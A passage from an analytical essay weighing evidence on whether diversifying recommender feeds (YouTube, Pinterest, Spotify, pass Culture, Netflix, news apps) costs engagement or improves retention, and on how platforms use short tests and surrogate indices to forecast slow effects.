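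Two features of the model probably inflate its estimate of how much engagement a platform would lose by adding variety. The requirement applies to every user and every type, so the platform must show each type even to the people who like it least. A firm that only wanted to raise average variety could start with the users who mind least. The retweet probabilities also stay fixed however many similar posts someone has seen, so the model excludes any engagement gained by relieving boredom.

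The types also don't reliably separate viewpoints. In the abortion data, #prolife and #prochoice belong to the same type, so a user could see all four types and still read only one side of the argument. The clusters in the gun-control data follow party lines more closely, but not consistently. These figures therefore mostly show how much engagement is lost by diversifying topics, although Baumann and colleagues present the work as a study of echo chambers.

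### Choosing items that are both appealing and different

The Twitter model treats all posts of one type as equally appealing to a given user. A real re-ranker works with individual items, so it can look for the unfamiliar ones a person is most likely to enjoy.

YouTube uses a method of this kind, which Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, describe. A determinantal point process gives every possible set of items a probability, and the probability is highest for sets whose items are both appealing and unlike each other. It needs a quality score q for each item, such as the predicted chance of a click, and a similarity s between each pair of items, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score for a pair is

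score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

For a longer list, the last factor becomes a determinant, a single number calculated from the table of all the similarities. If each item is an arrow whose direction represents its content, the determinant is the square of the volume the arrows span. Arrows pointing in nearly the same direction span almost no volume, so a list of near-duplicates scores close to zero.

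Suppose a feed already contains a football clip with a predicted click rate of 0.30, and the next slot could go to another football clip at 0.28 or a cooking clip at 0.20. The cooking clip has a similarity of 0 to the first clip, so that pair scores 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036. If the second football clip shows the same goal from another angle, with a similarity of 0.9, the football pair scores only 0.0013 and the cooking clip gets the slot. If it shows a different match, with a similarity of 0.5, the football pair scores 0.0053 and the football clip gets the slot. The two pairs score the same when the similarity between the football clips is about 0.7.

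There are far too many possible lists for a service to score them all. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* that YouTube's version builds the list one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the score most.

Wilhelm and colleagues report that the re-ranker substantially increased engagement on YouTube, both immediately and in the long term. YouTube had apparently been showing people too many similar videos to maximize viewing, as one would expect if viewers tire of repetition. But a firm that tunes such a system for engagement has no reason to keep adding variety once viewing starts to fall, so YouTube's gain doesn't show how much engagement it would lose by diversifying further.

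Experiments on news sites also suggest that how a service chooses varied items matters a great deal. Editors at NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, worried that personalisation would narrow the range of topics readers saw. The site first tried interleaving, which takes the best article from each topic in turn. With only six broad topics, the articles in fourth to sixth place often didn't interest the reader, and two articles from the same topic could still be almost identical.

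*Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) tests a method that takes the articles that best match the reader and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the rest, until the list is short enough. In a two-week A/B test against interleaving, the version that judged similarity with a language model made the lists more varied and raised the click rate. In a follow-up study, readers also found its recommendations more relevant. Because interleaving already diversifies the list, though more crudely, the test doesn't measure how adding variety affects clicks compared with a purely personalised list.

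Sonoda, Toriumi and Nakajima (2024), in *User Experiments on the Effect of the Diversity of Consumption on News*, reached a similar conclusion with users of the online edition of *Nikkei*, a Japanese business newspaper. Their recommender picks articles whose titles are as far apart in meaning as possible. This made the recommended lists more varied. It also made readers' clicks more varied when the system could first identify articles they were likely to click on. A service that diversifies from a pool of appealing articles loses less engagement, although the variety of readers' clicks doesn't show how many they made.

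### When a re-ranker goes too far

Determinantal point processes, which helped YouTube, can also greatly reduce engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one on pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other cultural activities. The government wants them to try new things, but most bookings are for books and films.

For ten days, about 400,000 users received one of three home pages. The first used the ordinary recommender. The second used 60 activities, selected for both variety and personal relevance from the 1,000 that best matched the user. The third used activities selected from the same 1,000 for variety alone. The diversity score gives points for categories, venues and genres that are new to the user.

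| Home page | Click rate | Change in clicks | Change in diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.54% | | |
| Variety and relevance | 0.34% | −37% | +12.1% |
| Variety alone | 0.29% | −46% | +14.6% |

The tradeoff was particularly bad in the last step, where ignoring relevance raised the diversity score by only another 2 percent and lost about 14 percent of the remaining clicks.

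Several design choices help explain why the loss was so large. The re-ranker filled 60 places from 1,000 candidates, so it could pick items far down the list of good matches. It also selected items at random, favouring varied sets, whereas YouTube's version always takes the best available item. Ibrahim and colleagues chose random selection to show users something different each time they refreshed the page and to help the service learn about their tastes. Relevance also seems to have had too little weight. In a trial on past data, the average match between users and recommendations fell by 24 percent, and the researchers now plan to give relevance more weight.

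The app's purpose also makes it a hard case, because it is harder to persuade a manga reader to consider the theatre than a football fan to watch a cookery clip. A publicly funded service may accept the lost clicks, but few companies that depend on advertising would.

### Variety in what people were not choosing by

A platform can lose much less engagement when it diversifies a feature that matters little to people's choices. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports an experiment at Pinterest, a service for finding and saving pictures, with 638,683 users in six English-speaking countries in spring 2023. When users clicked on a fashion picture, the service showed them similar pictures. For half of the users, a method called a determinantal point process widened the range of skin tones in those pictures.

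The share of result pages with all four of Pinterest's skin-tone categories in the first 20 pictures tripled. Users saw pictures from the two darker categories about a third more often and saved about 15 percent more of them. Total saves rose by 0.5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

This result doesn't rule out a loss, because given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 percent to a gain of about 4 percent. As the Reels example showed, Meta values gains as small as 0.15 percent, so a company could care about a loss too small for this experiment to detect. A later test with 838,304 users, which also varied body types, gave a more precise estimate of a 0.1 percent gain, with a range from a loss of 1.4 percent to a gain of 1.6 percent.

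The average also combines users who reacted differently. Those who had previously seen the widest range of skin tones, and had saved darker-skinned pictures most often, saved 11 percent more pictures overall. The effect on everyone else was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Pinterest had been showing the first group too little of what it wanted, so greater variety also improved personalisation for them.

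We can conclude little about topics or opinions from this experiment, because someone looking for a summer dress still saw summer dresses, but on a wider range of models. Users had also saved pictures from the new selection at about the same rate in the past as pictures from the old one. In the formula for the loss in a single session, p_B was therefore almost equal to p_A, so the loss is close to zero however many items the service replaces.

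### Better recommendations can increase both

A recommender has to give up engagement for variety only if it already makes the best use of its data. A service with a weak algorithm may be able to improve both at once.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with simpler ones. It models daily choices using five weeks of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears prominently on the home page. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything that day.

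The table compares three alternatives with the current system. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so a higher figure means less aggregate diversity.

| Recommendations | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

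Matrix factorisation, an older method, predicts what people will like from patterns in what everyone has watched. The current system produces both more viewing and more aggregate diversity than matrix factorisation does. Random recommendations spread viewing a little more evenly, but the platform loses much more engagement.

Netflix didn't switch its users to these alternatives, so the figures depend on the model. Zielnicki and colleagues checked it against an experiment that made some categories of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each group. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated well with the results (0.86). The true losses may be larger, because the model assumes that people would trust poor recommendations as much as the current ones.

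In the same model, users to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than average users who don't get that recommendation. Only about 7 percent of this difference comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The rest comes from choosing users who were already more likely to watch the title or who respond more strongly when they see it. An unfamiliar title keeps this advantage if it suits the viewers who see it, but loses most of it if the service adds it only for variety.

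These results concern diversity across all viewers. Each person might still watch a narrower range, as with Spotify's podcasts.

Something similar happened at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, which had been showing every reader the same ranking of articles. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2026) reports a month-long A/B test in which personal recommendations determined 20 percent of each article's ranking score. Readers clicked more, scrolled less and spent longer on the articles they opened. They also read a wider variety of articles and gave less of their attention to the most popular ones, because the old ranking had concentrated attention on the same stories.

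Holzleitner and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment in which Google News tested a new recommender. It raised the click rate in the recommended section by 30 percent, but the click rate for the home page as a whole didn't rise, because the section took clicks from other parts of the page. Measuring only one part of a service can also exaggerate a loss. Some pass Culture users who ignored the varied home page may have searched for what they wanted instead, in which case the app lost less activity than the 37 percent figure suggests.

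### The likely shape of the curve

The evidence suggests that as a repetitive feed becomes more varied, engagement rises, then levels off, and eventually falls. The earlier example, with ten slots and click rates of 0.30 for topic A and 0.20 for topic B, shows how this can happen. The table compares each mixture with a feed of ten A items, first with fixed click rates and then with rates that fall by 10 percent after each item on the same topic.

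| B items in ten slots | Fixed click rates | Users tire of each topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.3% | +4.3% |
| 3 | −10.0% | +7.8% |
| 5 | −16.7% | +4.8% |
| 6 | −20.0% | +0.8% |
| 7 | −23.3% | −5.0% |
| 10 | −33.3% | −33.3% |

If users tire, any mixture with up to six B items gets more clicks than the narrow feed of ten A items. But a company that constantly tests its feed has probably already settled near three B items, and adding more would reduce clicks. Adding one to those three would lose 0.6 percent of clicks, adding two would lose 2.8 percent, and adding four would lose 12 percent.

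Engagement can rise with diversity, level off and then fall, which helps to reconcile the studies. YouTube seems to have been on the rising part of this curve in 2018, when removing near-duplicates increased viewing. Pinterest's change was close to the flat part because the new pictures were about as appealing as the old ones. The Twitter model starts from the feed with the most engagement, so even a small guaranteed minimum of diversity lowers engagement. pass Culture diversified far into the falling part of the curve.

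It also means that the variety critics want is likely to reduce revenue. If adding a topic increases clicks, a company paid by engagement has a reason to add it without outside pressure. The remaining topics are ones that users find noticeably less appealing, and even a 0.6 percent loss is four times the gain that Meta reported for Reels.

The effect of viewpoint diversity on engagement is the least certain, because none of these experiments deliberately varied political opinions. The closest evidence is the earlier Facebook experiment, in which reducing like-minded content didn't measurably change the time people spent there. But little of the replacement content came from opposing sources, so we can't tell from this result how much engagement a platform would lose by showing many more opposing views.

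Assume that revenue falls in proportion to engagement and that future revenue is not discounted. Under the break-even rule, a platform that permanently loses 5 percent of its engagement, the loss that added so little variety in the Twitter data, gains from diversifying only if doing so prevents more than one in twenty of the departures that would otherwise occur. With a loss as large as pass Culture's, it would have to prevent more than one in three.

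## Whether varied consumption keeps users coming back

The retention argument is based on studies of Spotify, a Japanese news app and a recommendation service with billions of users. These studies mostly compare people who chose for themselves how widely to listen, read or watch. Experiments that change the recommendations are better evidence of whether variety itself brings people back. In some of these experiments, users returned more often, but the only measured gain was small, and variety that people didn't enjoy brought no benefit.

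### Generalists and specialists on Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) measured how varied people's listening was and checked who was still using the service a year later. Spotify's software describes each song with 40 numbers, learned from more than 850 million playlists. Together the numbers define a direction, and songs that often appear in the same playlists point in nearly the same direction.

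The generalist-specialist score first averages all the songs a person has played into a single arrow. It then measures how closely each song lines up with that average:

score = average over all plays of cos(angle between the song and the listener's average)

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Someone who plays one song over and over scores 1. Someone who splits their plays equally among four songs at right angles to one another scores 0.5. If 70 percent of the plays go to one of those songs and 10 percent to each of the others, the score is 0.72. Specialists therefore score high and generalists score low. Unlike entropy, the score depends on how different the songs are, so two Beatles songs count as much less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

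Anderson and colleagues calculated scores for tens of millions of subscribers active in July 2018 and tens of millions of free users. To avoid comparing heavy users with light ones, they grouped people by how many songs they had played. The table gives outcomes a year later, in percentage points above or below the average for all subscribers or all free users.

| Group | Specialists | Generalists |
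|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers: share who had left | +30 | +5 |
| Highly active subscribers: share who had left | +3 | −7 |
| Most active free users: share who had subscribed | +3 | +38 |

If average churn were 20 percent, half of the least active specialists would have left, compared with a quarter of equally inactive generalists. Among highly active subscribers, the score predicted churn better than the number of songs played.

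Anderson and colleagues point out that varied listening and staying with a service could both be signs of an engaged music lover, and they don't claim that the variety made people stay. Suppose a service has equal numbers of enthusiasts and casual listeners, and each year 10 percent of the enthusiasts and 30 percent of the casual listeners leave, whatever they play. If 80 percent of the enthusiasts but only 20 percent of the casual listeners listen widely, 14 percent of the wide listeners leave and 26 percent of the narrow ones. The groups differ by 12 percentage points even though variety has no effect on who leaves. Grouping people by activity reduces this problem but can't remove it, because someone may play music all day in the background and care little about it.

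Other results from the same data make a large causal effect less likely. Users' diversity scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019, and Anderson and colleagues treat musical diversity as a lasting trait. If they are right, adding a few unfamiliar songs to a specialist's playlists may not turn that person into a generalist. People also found much of the variety for themselves. Almost everyone's listening was more varied when they chose the music than when it came from Spotify's playlists and radio stations. Those whose listening became more varied over the year played more from their own collections and less from Spotify's selections. A platform that diversifies its recommendations is therefore supplying a different kind of variety from the kind associated with users staying.

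Specialists may also be the hardest group to persuade to listen more widely. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 free users, Spotify ordered the songs in some of its playlists either by popularity or by similarity to what the person usually played. Compared with ordering by popularity, ordering by similarity led specialists to play 26 percent more songs, but generalists only 10 percent more. The listeners most likely to leave thus responded most to familiar-sounding music. A popular song isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how specialists would react to more variety.

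### Matching similar readers in Japan

Toriumi and Yamamoto tried to make a fairer comparison in their data from the news app Gunosy by using propensity score matching, which compares people who are alike except in the behaviour being studied. They report that readers of varied articles had higher retention than readers of similar articles, by 0.28 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021.

A model first estimates each reader's propensity score, which is the probability that the reader belongs to the varied group, given recorded characteristics such as age and the number of articles read. The method then pairs each varied reader with a narrow reader who has about the same score, and compares how many in each group stayed. For example, if 30-year-olds who open ten articles a day have a 60 percent chance of reading widely, the method compares those who did read widely with those who didn't.

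Matching can only balance the characteristics included in the model, and Toriumi and Yamamoto don't list the ones they used. If the model left out how much people read, the varied group would contain more heavy readers, because people who read more articles can cover more topics. Even a detailed model would probably miss curiosity about the news, which could lead someone both to read widely and to keep the app.

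The paper calls the varied readers the "intervention group" and the difference in retention the "effect of intervention". These terms normally describe an experiment, but here the readers chose their own articles and the researchers changed nothing. The standard errors, 0.004 and 0.007, are small enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference, but they don't show whether the two groups differed in other ways.

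The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper gives no units, period or baseline. Suppose 60 percent of the narrow readers stayed. An effect of 0.28 could mean that 88 percent of the varied readers stayed if it is a difference in percentage points, 77 percent if it is a proportional increase, or 66 percent if it is a change in the logarithm of the odds, a unit many statistical models use. Each reading would justify a very different loss of clicks under the break-even rule. The paper also doesn't explain why the effect was so much smaller in 2021.

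### Infrequent visitors who became regulars

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google followed 2 million people who rarely visited a recommendation service with billions of users. After five months, only 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors. In a separate analysis of ten months of records, users who made this change took a median of 14 weeks.

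The people who became regulars consumed a wider range of topics as they visited more often, and the entropy of their consumption rose, but they also concentrated more on favourites. In a simplified example, someone watches four videos on four different topics, so the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four topics. Some months later, they watch 40 videos on eight topics: 20 on one, eight on another and two on each of the other six. Entropy has risen to about 2.26 bits, but the maximum for eight topics is 3, so their viewing is much more lopsided.

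Wang and colleagues measured this lopsidedness by how far each person's consumption was from an even split among the topics they had tried. It increased as people became regular users. The share of topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15 to 47 percent, and they also went back to the same items more often. The share of items they consumed for a long time or nearly to the end rose from under 20 to 46 percent.

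This gives some support to variety, but also to the familiar content that variety would replace. The pattern among new regulars is closer to a feed with a few dependable interests and a changing selection of others than to one that gives every topic equal space or shows only established favourites. Such a feed could still leave out the subjects critics most want people to see.

Some of the widening comes from consuming more items. To account for this, the researchers tried to predict who would become a regular from behaviour in the first four weeks, when everyone was still an infrequent visitor. Given one person who became a regular and one who didn't, their model picked the future regular about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar amounts, its accuracy fell to between 57 and 63 percent. Entropy remained one of the most useful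 signals, along with the time between visits to the home page. Variety therefore helped to predict later visits, but it was far from decisive.

### Rewarding a recommender for variety

Wang and colleagues then tested whether they could increase visits by encouraging varied consumption. The recommender in this experiment learned by reinforcement, which means that it tried recommendations, received a numerical reward for the user's response, and adjusted itself to earn more. The researchers multiplied the ordinary reward by a factor that depended on entropy:

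new reward = ordinary reward × e^(5 × change in entropy)

The change is the difference in the entropy of the person's last two weeks of consumption with and without the latest item. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms instead of the base-2 logarithms that give bits.

Suppose someone has watched 15 football videos and five cooking videos in the past two weeks. Another football video would slightly lower the entropy of their viewing history, so the recommender would get 0.93 times the ordinary reward for it. It would get 1.20 times the ordinary reward for a cooking video and 2.28 times for a first travel video. If the person ignores the travel video, both the ordinary reward and the new one are zero, so the recommender gains nothing by filling the page with subjects the user doesn't want.

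In a live A/B test, the new reward increased the number of topics people consumed, the company's measure of their overall enjoyment, and an indicator of how often they would visit in the long term. These improvements grew during the test. Because the service assigned users at random, people came back more often because of the change to the recommender, not because keen users happened to have broad tastes.

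It is harder to say how much of the gain came from variety itself, because the new reward also trained the recommender to find subjects that people would enjoy but hadn't yet tried. That may have improved the match between people and content. Earlier experiments in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separate these possibilities better. They tested two ways of making recommendations more varied on a service of similar size.

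One version rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices more evenly over the catalogue. The other quadrupled the reward when a person enjoyed something from a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. The table combines measurements on past data with results from live tests. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics, and accuracy measures how well the list picks out items the person went on to consume. The fourth column is the share of recommendations that were on a new topic and that the person enjoyed.

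| Recommender | Topic diversity | Accuracy | New and welcome | Enjoyment in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.784 | 0.070 | 0.037 | |
| Credit for spreading choices | 0.861 | 0.053 | 0.033 | No gain, or slightly worse |
| Credit for new topics people enjoyed | 0.860 | 0.063 | 0.044 | Higher |

The two altered recommenders were almost equally varied, and both were less accurate than the ordinary one. Only the one that found new topics people liked raised enjoyment, and this effect grew over six weeks. It also increased the number of days people returned. Chen and colleagues conclude that more diversity alone doesn't necessarily make a service better for its users.

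The kind of novelty mattered too. When the researchers rewarded the recommender for introducing new creators instead of new topics, overall enjoyment didn't change. In a separate two-week test, they marked successful discoveries in the history the recommender uses, so that it could recommend more like them, and enjoyment and return visits rose further. A single unfamiliar item may do little for retention unless the service detects that the person liked it and offers more.

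These results support the claim that people stay longer when a service finds more of what they like, but weaken the broader claim that simply showing a wider mix keeps more users. A recommender designed to find what people like could still leave them in a filter bubble, because it would drop a new topic as soon as they stopped responding to it.

### How much variety brings people back

YouTube published a figure for the size of the effect in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024), which reports a test of a re-ranker that estimates what a person is looking for on each visit. In the main experiment, the re-ranker estimated whether the person wanted videos from familiar channels or wanted to explore channels they had never watched.

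The re-ranker fills the page from the top. Each time it places a video, it assumes that the person rejected it and updates its estimate of what they want. Suppose it begins by putting the chance that someone wants to explore at 60 percent. It places a video from a new channel that an exploring user would enjoy with probability 0.30 and other users would not enjoy at all. If the person rejects the video, the chance that they want to explore falls to

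0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.51

A familiar channel is then more likely to get the next place. The page ends up covering both possibilities, in proportions that vary with the person and the moment.

In a live test, the number of people using YouTube each day rose by 0.05 percent and the company's measure of enjoyment by 0.09 percent. People also watched a wider range of topics, and this effect grew during the test. The researchers call the test long-term but don't say how long it lasted. They consider the gain in daily users important because few changes affect that number on a service as large as YouTube.

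The re-ranker showed fewer unfamiliar channels when people seemed to want familiar ones and more when they seemed ready to explore. For visits near the 80th percentile of predicted interest in exploring, it showed about as many videos from unfamiliar channels as before, yet people watched 4 percent more of them. Part of the improvement therefore came from better choices about when to show unfamiliar channels and which of their videos to show.

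The researchers also varied the strength of the re-ranker over an eightfold range. As the strength increased, recommendations became steadily more varied and less relevant. The number of daily users peaked halfway along the range, so return visits seem to follow a similar curve to clicks. A platform that cared only about bringing people back would still make its feed much less varied than it could.

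#### What happened when Pinterest removed variety

Pinterest has tested the opposite change by removing a step in its home feed that spaces out similar pictures. In an April 2026 post on the company's engineering blog, He, He and colleagues report that people without this step saved more pictures on the first day. By the second week, they were saving fewer than people with the ordinary feed, and their sessions had become shorter. In a test that removed the determinantal point process Pinterest was using at the time, time spent fell by more than 2 percent after the first week.

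This is one of the clearest examples of variety that seems to reduce engagement at first and then makes up the loss. It also happened much faster than in the earlier worked case, where the varied feed took 27 weeks to move ahead. A drop within two weeks is too quick to come mainly from people leaving the service, so boredom with repeated pictures is a likelier cause. He and colleagues add that the feedback loop then makes the feed even more repetitive.

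The post says that repetitive pictures probably make people less likely to return, but it gives figures only for saves and time spent, not for how many users left. The test compared Pinterest's usual variety with much less. It shows that the company would lose by removing the diversity step, which explains why it has one, but not whether adding more variety would help. The system measures similarity by features such as a picture's appearance, description and subject, so a person furnishing a kitchen might see a wider range of kitchens and some garden designs, all well within their existing interests.

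### When exploration finds a missed interest

A campaign on a Chinese short-video platform is an unusual test of exploration because it was meant to make people use the app less. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

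In a sample of 200,000 people, 18 percent of the treatment group and 2 percent of the control group received a reminder. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to learn otherwise. This resembles the earlier example of a user who liked two topics equally but saw only one because of a few unlucky early clicks. The reminders forced the system to try celebrity videos, and when users responded, it began to recommend related ones.

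If this explanation is right, exploration can gain a platform more engagement than it loses, even when nobody expects it to. A platform that measured only the immediate loss from replacing a better-ranked video would undervalue exploration. But the experiment measured time on the app, and a lasting increase in time doesn't prove that fewer people left. The campaign also promoted only one kind of content, celebrity videos. Once the system had detected a person's new interest in them, they could take space from other subjects, and the person's feed might end up no more varied than before. Exploration had helped the platform find a more engaging feed, which kept people up later.

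### From entertainment to news and politics

Nearly all of this evidence concerns music, video and pictures, where an unfamiliar item is usually harmless. Someone who dislikes a jazz track can skip it. But an article that attacks a reader's politics may irritate them, and they may blame the service for showing it. Irritation can also lead to replies and longer visits, as it did on Twitter, so opposing views could raise or lower retention.

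The Google experiments don't show whether a wider range of opinions keeps users coming back, even if some of the videos were political. Their topic clusters are based on patterns in what people consume one after another. Three channels that support the same party could fall into three clusters if their audiences differ, and someone who watched all three would count as having varied tastes. Two opposing channels with the same audience could fall into one cluster. A rise in the number of topics therefore doesn't measure the range of opinions.

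For news, the main evidence is the comparison of Gunosy readers, which isn't an experiment and doesn't measure political viewpoints. Research described by Northwestern University (2026) comes closer to politics, finding that more diverse social media feeds reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. That suggests a platform could make such a change without annoying its users, but people can enjoy two feeds equally and still visit one less often. The earlier Facebook experiment doesn't show whether a more politically diverse feed would reduce visits, because little of the content it added came from opposing sources.

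Reporting on Pinterest's post, Social Media Today suggested that similar methods could help combat "reinforcement bubbles" on social media. They might help someone whose feed has become repetitive, but spacing out similar pictures adds variety in topics and styles rather than in viewpoints.

### From subscriptions to advertising

Spotify's figures are also an uncertain guide to services funded by advertising. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether they play 300 songs or 280, so a more varied playlist that slightly reduces listening costs Spotify little immediate revenue. Spotify can recover that revenue if the playlist persuades even a few people not to cancel. An advertising service loses money with every lost view, so the same improvement in retention justifies a smaller loss of engagement. It also has no paid tier for free users to join, and generalists and specialists differed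 most in how often they moved from free to paid use.

YouTube and Pinterest depend mainly on advertising, which makes their experiments more relevant here. But these and the other experiments measured how often people visited and how much they did over weeks or months, which is too short a time to show that variety stopped people from leaving for good. In the lifetime-value formula, the results could reflect a rise in r, the weekly revenue from an active user, as easily as a rise in s, the chance that the user stays. More frequent visits are valuable to an advertising-funded firm, but they don't confirm that narrow feeds drive users away.

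YouTube's gain was also too small to offset more than a slight loss in engagement. If nothing else changed, 0.05 percent more daily users would make up for a loss of about 0.05 percent in time per user. YouTube didn't face that tradeoff, because viewing from its home page also rose. In the earlier example of a feed that already had the most profitable mixture of two topics, adding one more item from the less popular topic reduced clicks by 0.6 percent. To offset a lasting loss of that size, the extra variety would have to increase daily users by about twelve times as much as YouTube's re-ranker did.

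## Whether platforms can measure slow effects and act on them

A more varied feed can be worth more to a firm over several years and still fail the test that decides whether the firm releases it. In the earlier worked example, the varied feed was 9.5 percent behind after two weeks but 6.4 percent ahead after a year. A manager could read the two-week figures correctly and still drop a feed that the one-year figures would justify keeping.

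To capture the later gain, the firm needs a way to forecast it from early data. Its managers must also be willing to accept a visible loss for an estimated gain.

### What a short test can detect

According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. The firms care about results over quarters and years, but they can't keep every experiment going that long, so they extrapolate long-term effects from short tests.

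A large effect on retention is easy to detect, even in a week. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs only about 6,700 users in each group to detect a rise in weekly retention from 95 to 96 percent. Real effects are usually far smaller. YouTube's re-ranker, for instance, raised the number of daily users by 0.05 percent. If half of a service's users open it on a given day, detecting a rise of that size from one day's data would take about 63 million people in each group. Firms can reduce that number by averaging over many days and adjusting for how active each person was before the test, but a small service could hardly measure such an effect.

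*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) describes technology companies as "unable or unwilling" to measure effects on retention precisely, because doing so requires a very large, long-running experiment.

Delay is a separate problem. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised said that a ranking change on social media can affect daily users with a half-life of around one month, meaning that the effect takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Suppose a more varied feed immediately lowers viewing per user by 0.6 percent and eventually raises the number of daily users by 1 percent. If the second effect grows along a smooth curve with that half-life, then

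gain in daily users after t months = 1% × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

The gain is about 0.28 percent after two weeks, 0.5 percent after one month and 0.88 percent after three months. Total viewing is therefore about 0.3 percent below its old level when a two-week test ends. It recovers after about 40 days and settles about 0.4 percent above that level.

When YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page, the number of people watching each day increased, and the increase grew over a test of more than four months. There was no early loss, so a short test would have understated the benefit but led to the same decision.

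Short tests also miss some of the people who matter most to the retention argument. Users who have already left and don't open the app during the test are never included, so the test can't measure whether more variety would have brought them back.

Training a recommender to increase retention is harder than testing whether a finished one does. A click follows within seconds of the recommendation that produced it. But a person who scrolls past 200 videos a day has seen about 6,000 by the time a one-month retention figure is available, and there is no way to tell from that figure which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues called return visits a sparse, noisy and delayed signal with only a weak connection to any single recommendation, so they rewarded their recommender for the entropy of recent viewing instead.

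Most platforms have difficulty finding the weights in their ranking formula that keep the most users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who had no agreed method for doing this. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from past data are more precise, but they don't separate the effect of the content from differences between the people who chose it.

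### Forecasting retention from early signals

Medical researchers have long used surrogates, which are quick measures that stand in for slow outcomes, such as tumour size in place of survival. The simplest surrogate for a platform is the early value of the same measure, multiplied by a conversion factor. In the example above, the firm could multiply the two-week gain in daily users by 3.6 to estimate the eventual 1 percent gain. This would also multiply any random error by 3.6, and it works only if the firm knows the half-life.

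A more general method comes from Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, which combines several early measures into one forecast. A platform would apply it in three steps:

1. Take past users whose early behaviour and later retention are both known, and fit a formula that predicts the second from the first.
2. Run a short experiment and use the formula to predict the later retention of each person in it.
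3. Compare the average prediction for the people who got the new feed with the average for those who didn't.

Suppose the first step produces this formula:

chance of being active in six months = 0.20 + 0.06 × days active in week one + 0.02 × hours viewed in week one

People with the narrow feed are active on 4.0 days and watch for 5.0 hours, so their predicted chance of staying under the formula is 54 percent. People with a varied feed are active on 4.1 days but watch for only 4.8 hours, and their predicted chance is 54.2 percent. The index is therefore higher for the varied feed, even though viewing is 4 percent lower. A firm that used the index could approve a change that it would reject if it tested only viewing time.

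Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years using employment data from only the first six quarters, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from direct measurement.

#### How the forecasts go wrong

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for the method to work. Users must be assigned to the new feed at random. The early measures must capture everything about the new feed that affects later retention, a condition called surrogacy. The link between early behaviour and later retention must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data, which is called comparability.

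Surrogacy is hard to satisfy when a change to a feed is permanent. Users keep seeing the new feed after the test ends, so their behaviour in the first week can't reflect its whole effect. If a narrow feed starts to bore people only in the third month, its first-week results could match those of a broader feed even if retention later differs greatly.

The formula can also count a characteristic of users as an effect of the content. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to stay. Suppose free time explains the whole link between viewing hours and retention, so an extra hour of viewing doesn't keep anyone on the platform, but an extra active day does help. The varied feed then raises retention by 0.6 percentage points, but the index shows only 0.2 because it counts the lost viewing as a harm.

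An error of this kind can make a loss look like a gain. A feed full of clickbait might add half an hour of viewing in the first week but reduce active days by a tenth of a day. The index would show a gain of 0.4 points when the true effect was a loss of 0.6. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. Sigerson and colleagues point to Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment, where estimates from ordinary user data were often wrong about the long-term effect and sometimes had the wrong sign.

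Comparability fails when firms start trying to raise the surrogate itself. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between activity on day seven and activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

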